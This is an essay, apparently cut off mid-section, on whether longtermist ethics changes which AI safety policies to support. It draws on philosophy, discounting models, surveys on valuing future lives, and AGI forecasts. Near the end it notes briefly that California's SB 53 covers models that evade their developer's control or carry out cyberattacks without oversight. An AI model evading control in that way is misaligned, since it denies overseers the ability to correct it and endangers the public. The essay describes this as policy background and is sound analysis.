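# Longtermism and the case for AI safety: does concern for the far future change which policies to support?

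## Longtermism and the claim that it makes no difference to AI policy

Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority. It took shape among philosophers and donors in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. It is one of the arguments that led people into AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, because an AI system that killed everybody would also prevent all future lives, and there may be an enormous number of them.

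Many people who take AI risk seriously think the case for reducing it doesn't need to mention future generations. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, complained that effective altruists kept introducing AI risk by asking how much their listeners valued descendants in the year 30,000. His own, blunter pitch was that if you are under about 50, AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He relied on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had put the chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Alexander thought the case for work on pandemics and nuclear war didn't need to mention the far future either, since the typical project in those fields aims to prevent a disaster in the next 10 to 30 years.

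Two months earlier, Neel Nanda (2022) had argued in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* that if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, that is enough to justify working on it (for engineered pandemics, his threshold was 0.1%). His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20%. Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gives much more weight to people alive today than to people in the distant future and does not really call himself a longtermist. He found that his disagreements with longtermism had "basically no important implications" for what he did. He noted that people already insist that bridges and planes fail far less often than one time in a thousand, without needing a theory of future generations.

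The journalist Matthew Yglesias reached a similar view in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, an August 2022 column in his newsletter Slow Boring. By then Cotra had moved her median date up to 2040. Suppose, Yglesias wrote, that somebody studying a bed-net programme discovered a new malaria parasite likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now living. The job would be to convince everyone that the parasite was real, and nobody would have to adopt the outlook that had led the researcher to study malaria. Yglesias thinks the contentious part of the case about AI is likewise the factual claim, and that anyone who accepts it will hardly need persuading to care. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says that the bad case is "lights out for all of us". He was describing the danger, not taking a position on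 longtermism, but his "us" refers to the same people as Alexander's "you and everyone you know".

### What longtermists believe

The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading proponent of longtermism, replied in the comments on Alexander's post and distinguished two claims. Longtermism, in his slogan, is the view that the interests of future generations are "a key moral priority of our time", while strong longtermism holds that they are *the* key priority. MacAskill prefers to promote the weaker claim because he is more confident of it and thinks the stronger one would currently recommend the same actions most of the time.

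In his New York Times essay *The Case for Longtermism* (2022), MacAskill gives the basic argument that future people count, that there could be very many of them, and that people today can make their lives better. To support the first claim, he asks the reader to imagine dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail. A child who cuts herself on the shards in a hundred years is hurt just as much as one who does so next week.

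Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend the stronger claim with estimates of how many people are still to come. Their cautious estimate is 100 trillion, or some 12,500 for every person now alive. It assumes that ten billion people live in each century and that humanity lasts a million years, which is about normal for a mammal species. Their main estimate, 10²⁴, depends on small probabilities of space settlement and of conscious digital minds.

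A large future matters to a decision only if the decision can affect it, and the effects of most actions fade. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some conditions last extremely long once the world enters them, such as extinction, or control of the world by a superintelligent AI or by a dictator who owns one. An action that shifts the odds between such conditions today has an effect that does not fade.

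They assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert 1% of those cases. Together, these assumptions imply that the spending would reduce the risk by one part in 100,000. With 100 trillion future people, that would save a billion lives in expectation, or 100 lives for every $100. Bed nets against malaria, their benchmark for doing good in the near term, save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Both assumptions about AI are their own judgment, and they say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. But even if the spending were a thousand times less effective than they assume, it would still save four times as many lives per dollar as bed nets.

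The event in that sum is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent tyranny that left most people alive would also qualify.

Much depends on who counts. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through what it does to people who already exist. Extinction is then terrible for the eight billion who die, while the trillions who never come to exist lose nothing, because they are never there to lose it. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who may or may not come to exist count as well, and the trillions dominate the sum. (Philosophers also use "person-affecting" for a wider family of views. On some of these, as Greaves and MacAskill point out, it still matters whether a large future population under AI rule lives well or badly.)

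Much also depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a benefit counts for less because it comes later. At 2% a year, a life saved a century from now counts for about a seventh of a life saved today, and a life saved in 500 years for about one twenty-thousandth. At that rate, equal yearly benefits add up to no more than about fifty years' worth, however long humanity lasts. Greaves and MacAskill treat a zero rate as close to essential, because the argument fails if people discount welfare even modestly just for coming later. They report that nearly all moral philosophers favour a zero rate but economists are divided. In the survey of specialists they cite, 38% agreed with a zero rate.

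### Near events with far effects

Some of the confusion comes from the word "longtermism" itself. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, distinguishes between trying to influence events far in the future and caring about the distant effects of near-term events. Benjamin Franklin did the former when he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to be paid out partly after 100 years and the rest after 200. An AI safety researcher expects dangerous systems within a decade or two, if not sooner, and wants to change what happens then. If she is a longtermist, it is because of how much weight she gives to everything that would follow.

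AI safety is therefore longtermist only in its concern for effects on the far future. Critics who say nobody can predict the year 3000 have a strong case against a plan to steer events in that year, but a weaker one against a plan to prevent extinction in the 2030s. Longtermists still have to believe that if humanity survives the 2030s, it will probably survive for a long time afterwards.

Lifland's distinction also complicates Alexander's advice. Alexander prefers to talk to non-philosophers about "existential risk", a term whose definition includes the long-term future, but his pitch describes imminent human extinction, or more exactly the listener's own imminent death. Nanda noticed this mismatch. A disaster that kills almost everyone is much easier to cause than one that kills literally everyone, including Australian farmers and the crews of nuclear submarines. The difference matters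 a great deal to longtermists, because survivors might rebuild, but Nanda says he doesn't care about it as much.

### The convergence thesis

Nanda and Yglesias mainly argue that the danger to living people is reason enough to act. Alexander goes further and asks whether longtermism ever leads to conclusions that "thoughtful short-termism" does not. He answers "pretty rarely, in ways that rarely affect real practice".

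That is a version of the convergence thesis, the claim that longtermists and people with shorter horizons should support the same policies in practice. A shorter-horizon view counts only people alive now, or them and their near descendants. The thesis supposes that a longtermist and someone with a shorter horizon agree on how likely a catastrophe is, how far a policy would reduce that likelihood and what the policy costs. It claims that in the choices governments, donors and voters actually face, the same option is best by both sets of values. Because the thesis assumes agreement on the facts, disagreement about the probability of catastrophe is not evidence against it. Invented dilemmas are not evidence against it either, because it covers only real choices. Alexander constructed a dilemma in which one option was guaranteed to lift a billion people out of poverty, then dismissed it because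 nobody is ever offered that choice.

Alexander does allow exceptions. A longtermist might pay to raise economic growth by 0.01% a year if the gain compounds over centuries. The economy would be only about 1% larger after a hundred years, but about 10% larger after a thousand. A longtermist might also work on gradually changing a civilisation's values, over generations, to ones that help people flourish. Alexander rarely sees longtermists do either, except where the work also has nearer benefits. He thinks this is because most of them expect AI either to end civilisation or to transform it beyond recognition within a hundred years. They therefore try to influence how that turns out, as would a thoughtful person planning for the next century. This explanation depends on a forecast about technology. If the turning point did not arrive, slow compounding changes would matter again, and the two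 groups' priorities would diverge even though nobody's ethics had changed.

Agreement of this kind deserves some distrust. If adding 100 trillion people to a moral calculation changes no decision, the calculation should be checked. Greaves and MacAskill borrow the phrase "surprising and suspicious convergence" and apply it to the idea that bed nets might also happen to be the best thing for the far future. The forum post *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* gives informal arguments that convergence would not be surprising, but stops short of arguing that it happens. For AI, at least, there is an obvious reason for convergence, since the event that would kill people alive today would also prevent later generations from existing. This explains why both sides want to prevent it, but does not show that they want to equally strongly.

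Other writers use the claim to criticize longtermism. The newsletter Nonzero answered MacAskill's essay with *The Case for Shorttermism*, which calls concern for the unborn right and laudable but questions whether saving the world depends on it. In *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?* (2025), a critic argues that longtermism has produced no advice that is both new and usable, and calls it boring where others call it radical. This would trouble some longtermists less than the critic expects. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) describes the standard case for longtermism as concerning a small set of risks and a small set of choices. A longtermist who accepts only that case can agree with everyone else about nearly everything and still disagree about a few very large decisions.

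MacAskill has said things that seem to support both sides. His newspaper essay describes a "remarkable overlap" between what is best for people now and what is best for posterity, and its examples include clean energy, pandemic prevention and the control of AI. Yet under Alexander's post he wrote that he doubts the two groups agree on what is best to do, and that any agreement would be "a very fragile state of affairs". The two statements are compatible, since policies can be good on both views without being the best on both. He argued that the agreement could break as more money and attention went into reducing existential risk, or as the evidence changed. If AI progress slowed and the near-term danger receded, people who had joined to save their own lives would have no particular reason to stay, while a longtermist would look for the next-best way to protect the future. He did concede to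 Alexander that a sane world would be doing far better on global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

### Four questions about a policy

Whether longtermists and non-longtermists should support the same policies is several questions, and the answer could be yes for some and no for others. For example, a government might be considering a programme to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

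Deciding whether the programme is worth having at all means asking whether its benefits exceed its costs. If it passes this test on its benefits to living people alone, adding its benefits to future people cannot make it fail. The two outlooks can therefore disagree only about programmes that fail when future people are not counted.

Longtermism could still affect how much to spend on the programme. The first million dollars may buy a lot of safety and the thousandth million much less. Two ministers could both vote for the programme but disagree about when to stop spending, because one thinks 12,500 times as many lives are at stake as the other does.

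Concern for the far future may also affect how much priority AI safety gets over other causes. Money and careers devoted to AI safety can't also go to fighting malaria, and Nanda's 1% threshold cannot settle that choice, because it concerns the size of the danger, not how much one more person or dollar would reduce it. Lifland made rough cost estimates and concluded that putting existential risk first may require caring about future people. Yglesias replied that the idea of prioritising is "a little bit fake". He wrote that he does almost everything he usefully can about AI risk, which takes hardly any time for a columnist with few specific AI policies to advocate, while a tenth of his subscription revenue goes to global health. That may be true of a columnist, but a foundation with a fixed budget or a graduate choosing between two careers does face the trade-off.

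The last decision is how fast to build the most powerful systems. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually every domain, might cure diseases and lengthen the lives of people now alive. If it were delayed, some of them would die before it arrived. People born centuries later would lose much less from a delay, but they have a great deal to lose if the development of superintelligence goes badly. MacAskill worried that people who care only about the present generation might hear how good aligned AI could be for them, judge the risk small by comparison, and push to build it sooner.

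## How far ordinary concern for children and grandchildren reaches

A child born in 2026 will turn 74 in 2100 and may live for years after that. If she has a child of her own at 30, that child will turn 74 in 2130. So a couple who became parents this year, and who never think beyond their grandchildren, already care about people who may be alive more than a century from now. (They may have living parents too, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that concern for grandchildren and for grandparents roughly cancels out when people decide how soon to build superintelligence.)

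This concern may not stop at grandchildren. Someone who loves her grandchildren wants them to be happy, and their happiness will depend partly on how their own grandchildren fare. If concern passes down like this without weakening, love of one's family turns into longtermism. Law and Syropoulos (2025) describe one tradition of taking a very long view, the seventh-generation principle, under which people should consider how every decision will affect the seventh generation ahead. People often attribute the principle to the Great Law of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy.

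Generations also overlap, as the economist John Quiggin points out in *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), so a government that discounts future welfare favours some living people over others. With a rate of 3% a year and 25 years between generations, people over 50 count twice as much as their children and four times as much as their grandchildren. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reject the 3% rate that doesn't depend on concern for the unborn.

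### A model of concern that passes down the generations

Economists have a simple model of this kind of concern, which goes back to Robert Barro's *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* (1974). Barro wanted to know whether people feel richer when their government borrows money that later taxpayers must repay. He showed that the shortness of human life doesn't affect the answer as long as gifts and bequests connect each generation to the next.

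Suppose that each generation values its own lifetime welfare, u, plus a fraction b of its children's total welfare:

V₀ = u₀ + bV₁

The children's total welfare, V₁, includes their concern for their own children, so V₁ = u₁ + bV₂. Putting that into the first equation, and repeating the step for each later generation, gives

V₀ = u₀ + bu₁ + b²u₂ + b³u₃ + …

In the model, generation n has a weight of bⁿ even if nobody thinks about great-great-grandchildren, because parents care about everything their children care about. If parents cared only about their children's own comfort, the series would end after bu₁.

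If every generation is equally well off, the value of b determines how far the concern reaches:

| b | Share of all weight on parents, children and grandchildren | Weight of the seventh generation ahead | Total weight, in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 0.8% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 27% | 48% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 3% | 93% | 100 |
| 1 | no fixed share | 100% | no limit |

The model can therefore describe either a parent with a short horizon or a longtermist, depending on b. When b is 0.9, the seventh generation still gets substantial weight, but after 100 generations, or about 3,000 years, the weight has fallen to less than 0.003%. If humanity lasts a million years, about 33,000 generations are still to come. A longtermist deciding about extinction would weigh them all equally, while for a parent with b at 0.9 their combined weight would equal that of only ten generations at full weight.

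No one has a good measurement of b. Becker and Barro (1986), in *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility*, assume that it is below 1 for a parent with one child. They call such parents "selfish", meaning that they value a little more consumption for themselves above a little more for the child. They make this assumption to keep the sum finite in an unchanging family. Inheritances can't settle the value of b either, because people also leave money behind for the pleasure of giving, to control their children, or because they die sooner than they expected (Groth, *Bequests and the modified golden rule*, lecture notes, 2016). Groth cites an estimate that intended gifts and bequests account for only about half of net wealth accumulation in the United States.

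Family size matters as well, because b in the equation above is the weight on the whole next generation. A parent who provides alone for two children, and gives each a weight of 0.6, gives the next generation a weight of 1.2. If every later generation did the same, distant descendants would count for more in total than near ones, even though each one counted for less. Groth rules this out by assuming that concern for each descendant shrinks faster than the number of descendants grows.

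### What discount rates do to later generations

Governments make a similar choice when they set a discount rate. If a policy brings the same benefit every year forever, the first century accounts for 1 − (1 + r)⁻¹⁰⁰ of its total value at a yearly discount rate of r.

| Yearly rate | Equivalent b for a 25-year generation | Share of value in the first century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.78 | 63% |
| 2% | 0.61 | 86% |
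| 3% | 0.48 | 95% |
| 7% | 0.18 | 99.9% |

In 2023 the United States government lowered its main discount rate to 2%. In 2025 the Trump administration revoked that guidance and restored the 2003 version, which has agencies use both 3% and 7%. The British Treasury has long used 3.5% for the first 30 years, then lower rates in steps down to 1% after 300 years. On that schedule, the first century accounts for about 92% of the present value of a constant benefit, so even a declining rate gives little weight to everyone born later. For effects on life and health, the Treasury starts at 1.5%.

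A government can use an official discount rate of 3% and still think its citizens' grandchildren matter as much as the citizens themselves. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, sets out the formula economists commonly use for the discount rate, r = δ + ηg. Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and η reflects how much less an extra pound is worth to someone richer. Only δ, the rate of pure time preference, reduces the weight of people's welfare because it comes later, so only δ corresponds to b.

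The economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern disagreed about how quickly to cut carbon emissions, and much of their disagreement was about δ, the yearly rate at which to discount future welfare. Mogensen reports that Nordhaus set δ at 1.5%. Stern rejected pure time preference as unethical and set δ at 0.1% only to allow for the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct. At Nordhaus's rate, the first century accounts for about 77% of the value of a constant stream of welfare, compared with less than 10% at Stern's. Stern's position is close to longtermism, though he reached it while working on climate policy.

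### How people weigh future lives

Surveys have asked people directly how they would trade lives now against lives later. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, put such choices to about 2,500 American households in telephone interviews in 1990 and 1991. A typical question offered two pollution programmes that cost the same, one saving 100 lives now and the other saving 200 lives in 25 years. A follow-up question changed the numbers, or in one of the polls the number of years. From the answers, Cropper and colleagues worked out how many future lives the median respondent treated as equal to one life today:

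| Years until the lives are saved | Lives equal to one today | Implied yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 17% |
| 10 | 3 | 11% |
| 25 | 6 | 7% |
| 50 | 11 | 5% |
| 100 | 44 | 4% |

These are steep rates, and some people discounted the future much more. When asked to choose between saving 100 lives today and 7,000 lives in a century, 47% chose the 100. About 10% preferred saving fewer lives later to saving more today.

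The weight of a life falls to about a sixth in the first 25 years but takes the next 75 years to fall by another factor of seven, so no single value of b fits these answers. If the 25-year rate had held for the whole century, the last figure would have been about 1,600 lives. People seem to distinguish sharply between now and later, but less sharply between one distant date and another.

Many respondents' answers may not have reflected how much they valued future lives. In the poll around Washington, Cropper and colleagues asked people who always chose to save lives in the present why they did so. About 31% said that technology would find ways to save people in the future, and another 15% said that the future was uncertain. These reasons are predictions, and a respondent who expects a cure by 2015 can still think that a life in 2015 is worth just as much as a life in 1991.

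Cropper and colleagues found that at horizons of 25 years or more, people with children under 18 at home had discount rates about 1.5 percentage points higher than people without. This is the opposite of what we would expect if concern for children made people look ahead. At five or ten years there was no significant difference. Their explanation is that parents want to protect their children while they are still children, and in 25 years those children will be adults who can look after themselves. Concern for a particular child can evidently lead a parent to give less weight to the distant future.

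Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, put the trade-off to 401 respondents in different ways and found that many versions showed no preference for the current generation. *How to measure time preferences* lists seven formats that Frederick compared, including choosing between two programmes, rating them, and "matching", in which respondents supply the number of future lives that would make two programmes equally good. Matching produced lower discount rates than choosing. If the same people can look impatient or impartial depending on the format, the figure of 44 lives is weak evidence of what Americans believe about the people of 2090.

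Later surveys have asked about generations instead of dates. *Do people favour policies that protect future generations* reports a representative British survey of nearly 10,000 people about life-saving health policies and flood protection. Only a minority chose the option that did most for their own generation. In *How much do we value future generations*, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues surveyed four countries and found that most people said they cared about future generations. Many would have accepted a somewhat lower standard of living to help them, but many respondents also opposed specific policies on global warming or the national debt that would require sacrifices today.

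*Discounting Beyond Death*, a much smaller online study with 138 respondents, found that people discounted their own descendants differently from future generations in general. One possible explanation it offers is that concern falls as the family connection weakens, then stops falling once descendants seem like strangers. With so few respondents, this is only a suggestion, but it fits the pattern in Cropper's figures and matches an argument that philosophers reached by other means. Unlike surveys about extinction, all these surveys concern people who will exist in any case.

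### Chains of love

The Australian philosopher John Passmore gave the best-known account of how family love might reach the distant future. He argued in 1974 that people love their children and often their grandchildren, and that part of loving them is wanting them to be able to love and care for their own. Each generation looks only a little way ahead, but together they form an unending chain. The idea is much like Barro's, but Passmore asked each generation to leave its children a world in which they can care for their own children, rather than to add up an infinite series.

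John Rawls relied on a similar link in 1971. He imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing which generation they belong to. To give them a reason to save for later generations, he assumed that they care about their immediate descendants, as heads of families do. He later dropped this assumption and had them choose the rule they would want earlier generations to have followed. This version rests on fairness and doesn't require anyone to feel affection for their descendants. He never thought that the date of a person's life could itself be a reason to discount it.

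The economist Herman Daly saw a problem with using family love as a guide to the distant future. Your great-great-grandchild will also be the great-great-grandchild of fifteen other people in your generation, most of whom you can't identify. The number of ancestors a descendant has in your generation doubles with each later generation. After thirty generations it would exceed a billion, so family lines must have merged many times, and your descendants are probably much the same people as everybody else's. Barro's model avoids the problem because, as Groth points out, it treats families as separate lines, as if each child had only one parent.

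For Daly, this makes care for distant descendants a matter for the whole community. You can leave a house to your daughter, but most of what you could do for a great-great-grandchild would also benefit the descendants of fifteen strangers, and each of those strangers has a reason to leave the job to you. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would threaten all these descendants, so in that case at least, someone who cares only about her own family line has a reason to support the same protection as someone who cares about humanity.

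Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, argues that much of what living people value depends on other people coming after them. He asks how you would react if you knew that you would live out a normal life but that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after your death. He thinks most people would be badly shaken, and that many cancer researchers, for example, would come to see their work as pointless. He thinks people would still despair if everyone instead became infertile, even though nobody, including the people they love, would die early.

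People who care only about the living still have a reason to want new people to exist, because some of what living people work on depends on there being people later. A researcher whose work may become useful in fifty years needs there to be people then, and perhaps in five hundred years. This reason extends further than love for particular children, but probably not as far as longtermism. It is hard to see why the researcher's work would mean ten times as much to her if humanity were going to last ten million years instead of one million.

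### Where concern for descendants levels off

The usual objection to pure time preference is that a person's date of birth has no bearing on how much she matters. Mogensen replies that we may care more about some people than others without thinking that anyone matters less. He cares most about his wife, but he doesn't believe that she has a higher moral status. Perhaps we may likewise favour our children over our grandchildren, and our grandchildren over more distant descendants. Mogensen calls this "discounting for kinship". Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also give special duties as one reason for caring less about people further in the future.

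The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out a limit to this kind of discounting. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody. This extra concern shrinks as the tie weakens, but it can't become negative, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger living today. A constant discount rate breaks this rule. Mogensen calculates that at 1.5% a year, one person now counts for as much as 1,710 people in 500 years. Justifying that by kinship would mean valuing one of your own people above 1,710 living strangers, which he thinks would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty".

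Suppose a woman has b at 0.5, so that her concern for her family adds up to two generations' worth, and she gives strangers a hundredth of the weight she gives herself, whenever they live. Over 33,000 generations, her concern for strangers would add up to about 330 generations' worth. More than 99% of what is at stake for her in human survival would then come from people she regards as strangers. Whether she becomes a longtermist therefore depends far less on her feelings about great-grandchildren than on whether her concern for strangers extends to people who don't exist yet.

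Kinship gives no reason to care less about strangers because they live later. A Swede deciding whether to help Bangladeshis now or in 2126 is equally unrelated to both groups. Mogensen suggests that this changes when all of humanity acts together. In his example, Hiroko and Nadezhda can jointly rescue two of three drowning people: Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger. Neither woman has a family reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save the two children. Similarly, the people now alive might together have special reason to favour the next generation, because its members are all somebody's children. That could justify a shared discount rate for a worldwide decision. But Stefan Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, argues that this discount would still be too small to defeat longtermism. Almost everyone would agree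 that a chance to help a quadrillion unrelated people alive today would outweigh nearly everything else. If distant descendants matter at least as much as unrelated people alive today, a chance to help a quadrillion of them would also outweigh nearly everything else.

### Grandchildren who might never exist

Suppose an AI catastrophe kills everyone in 2040. A child born in 2026 dies at 14, which is about the worst thing her parents can imagine. The grandchild they expected in 2056 is never born. Had they survived, they might have grieved for that too, but few parents would say that the grandchild had lost eighty years of life. Family concern is mainly about how people fare, given that they will exist, whereas longtermist arguments about extinction are mostly about whether people will exist at all.

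This difference is less clear in the economists' model. In Becker and Barro's version, having more descendants makes the founder of a family better off, so a generation that is never born counts as a loss. But it counts only to the extent that the founder wanted descendants. On an impersonal view, the missing lives would matter even if nobody alive wanted children.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues both sides in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*. His non-utilitarian self wants future people to have good lives but denies that adding more people is a benefit. His utilitarian self replies that this distinction is hard to maintain, because a serious climate policy changes who meets whom and which children they have. Within a few generations, the people alive are different from those who would have lived without the policy, so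 someone who supports it for the sake of future people can't have particular individuals in mind.

The non-utilitarian can accept that, because future grandparents care about their grandchildren, whoever they turn out to be. The utilitarian then asks him to compare three worlds. In world A, five billion people have lives rated 8 out of 10. In world B, those people's lives are rated 8.1, and another five billion people have lives rated 7. In world C, ten billion people have lives rated 8. B seems better than A, since the original people's lives improve and adding the others is supposed to be neutral. C seems better than B, since half the people gain a lot and the rest lose very little. But then C must be better than A, even though they differ only in the extra five billion people.

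The non-utilitarian admits he is puzzled but isn't persuaded, because counting extra lives as benefits also has strange results. It would justify creating vast numbers of people who suffer horribly, as long as enough barely good lives were created too. Karnofsky sympathises with both sides. He says that if these were the only arguments for reducing existential risk, he would spend part of a billion dollars on it, but probably not most. Like Nanda, though, he thinks the danger from AI is large enough to deserve attention without them.

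### Whether distant people count for less

Since kinship doesn't justify a large enough discount, Riedener looks for other reasons to care less about far-future people, those living perhaps ten thousand or a hundred thousand years from now, than about living strangers. He groups people of the next couple of hundred years with our contemporaries, so his argument doesn't apply to our great-great-grandchildren.

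One of Riedener's reasons concerns authenticity. He compares caring about the far future to the case of Leah, who teaches Zen but has never felt the clarity she praises to her students. She organises her life around a value she doesn't appreciate, and something is wrong with such a life. Riedener assumes that a good life consists of things such as friendship, art and achievement, and that these will eventually take forms we can't imagine. We know roughly what we are hoping for when we want a stranger in Ukraine to do well, but we can want this for people in the far future only in the abstract, because we can't appreciate what a good life would be for them.

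Riedener's other reason concerns meaning. In one example, Egan donates sperm and Djamila raises the child, who has a very good life. Both helped cause that life, but it adds far more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because her care and character shaped it. Our influence on someone a million years from now would be even more remote than Egan's influence on the child. Riedener concludes that we often have most reason to help people nearer to us in time, even when an action aimed at the far future would do more good in expectation.

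Both of Riedener's reasons depend on how a person's own life goes, and a critic could call them self-indulgent when trillions of lives may be at stake. They also depend on assumptions that he acknowledges are controversial. If pleasure is what makes a life good, for example, we can fully appreciate distant people's pleasure. He uses these reasons to argue only that the far future should not settle nearly every decision. He thinks we should probably do much more for it than we do now, and that the United States should plausibly increase its investment in AI safety.

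Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what rights future people have. He calls them "expected persons", meaning people who are likely enough to exist. Floris argues that if we spend money on trivial pleasures instead of preventing climate damage that would occur two thousand years from now, we wrong the people of that time, even if a later generation repairs the damage before it reaches them. He concludes that they already have rights against us.

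But expected persons have weaker rights than living people. Floris compares the chance to educate a poor community with actually educating it. The chance is valuable only because the education is, so the education is worth more. In the same way, he argues, we value expected persons only because we value actual persons, so actual persons have a higher status. Expected persons will gain that status when they come into existence. Until then, their vital interests can still outweigh our trivial ones, but living people take priority when the interests are equally serious, as when the same money could feed people who are starving today.

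Floris takes this to rule out strong longtermism but not the weaker kind. So a person can be a longtermist without regarding future people as her equals, and loving her grandchildren does not by itself make her one. His argument is less helpful on extinction. His main examples involve people who will exist and whose lives we could make worse, and he does not discuss how many weaker claims it would take to outweigh a stronger one. His account also gives future people rights because they are likely to exist. If humanity dies out in the 2030s, the people of the year 4000 will never exist, and it is unclear whether preventing their existence could violate those rights.

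## Whose lives current AI policy proposals affect, and when

Whether AI policy needs a longtermist justification depends partly on when an AI catastrophe would happen. Most people alive today would still be alive to suffer one in 2040. A catastrophe in 2200 would harm none of them, so only people who cared about later generations would have a reason to prevent it.

### When experts expect advanced AI

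The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The median expert sees an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI is a single commercial system that outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. Together, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance that it comes after 2100 or never.

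A larger survey in 2023 produced a similar date. It covered 2,778 authors who had presented work at leading AI conferences, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group, made up largely of junior AI professionals, that expected faster progress. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, and 90% by 2040.

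The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks an earlier milestone, the "automated coder". An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, where a more cautious colleague gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they would be too early if a law slowed it down.

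The later dates may be too late, because experts and superforecasters both underestimated how quickly AI would improve on three standard tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In the spring 2026 survey, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, and the median forecasts were between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

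The leading laboratories also expect AI to do more of the work of building AI, which could bring all these dates forward. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted. Anthropic doesn't think it inevitable that AI will design its own successors without human help, but thinks this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, but admits that it does not yet know how to reach self-improving AI safely.

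Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

### When a catastrophe might happen

Powerful AI could exist for a long time without causing a disaster, so the date of AGI is only a rough guide to the date of the danger. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey in May and June, the institute asked directly about the danger. It wanted the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depended on how fast AI improves up to 2030:

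| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In both scenarios, half of the century's risk comes by 2050, when someone who is 30 now will be 54. If we draw a straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures for rapid progress, the risk over the next ten years is about 2%, or a fifth of the century's risk.

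Most of these forecasts stop at 2100, so they can't show how much danger lies beyond it. In its 2023 survey of AI authors, the research group AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and asked others how likely this was within the next 100 years. The median answer to both questions was 5%. If researchers thought much of the danger lay in later centuries, the time limit should have lowered the answer. This is weak evidence, because different people answered each version and 5% is the sort of round number people give when they are unsure.

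### Laws with a threshold of fifty people

The dates suggest that most people now alive have a stake in AI policy. But a particular law might have another purpose, so it is worth checking what harm each proposal is meant to prevent.

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that evade their developer's or user's control. It also covers models that, without meaningful human oversight, carry out cyberattacks or do things that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did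 them.

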